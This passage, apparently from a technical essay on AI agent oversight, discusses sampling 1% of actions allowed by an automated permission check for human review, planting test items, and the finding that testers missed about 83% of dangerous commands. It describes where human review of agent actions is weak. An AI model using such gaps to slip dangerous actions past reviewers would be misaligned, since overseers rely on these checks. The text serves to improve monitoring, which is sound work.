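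A developer could reduce this bias by restoring the prompt for a random 1% of the actions the check allows. Over 100,000 allowed actions, that would produce 1,000 prompts and, at the old rate, about 30 refusals, and the developer could ask for a reason after each refusal. Users might read the prompts more carefully because they would be rare. But even early in their sessions, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the developer would still need planted items to measure how reliable the answers were. An overnight run would also stall at its first prompt. The developer could let the action proceed and ask about it in the morning, but by then the user would be judging the result as well as the decision.
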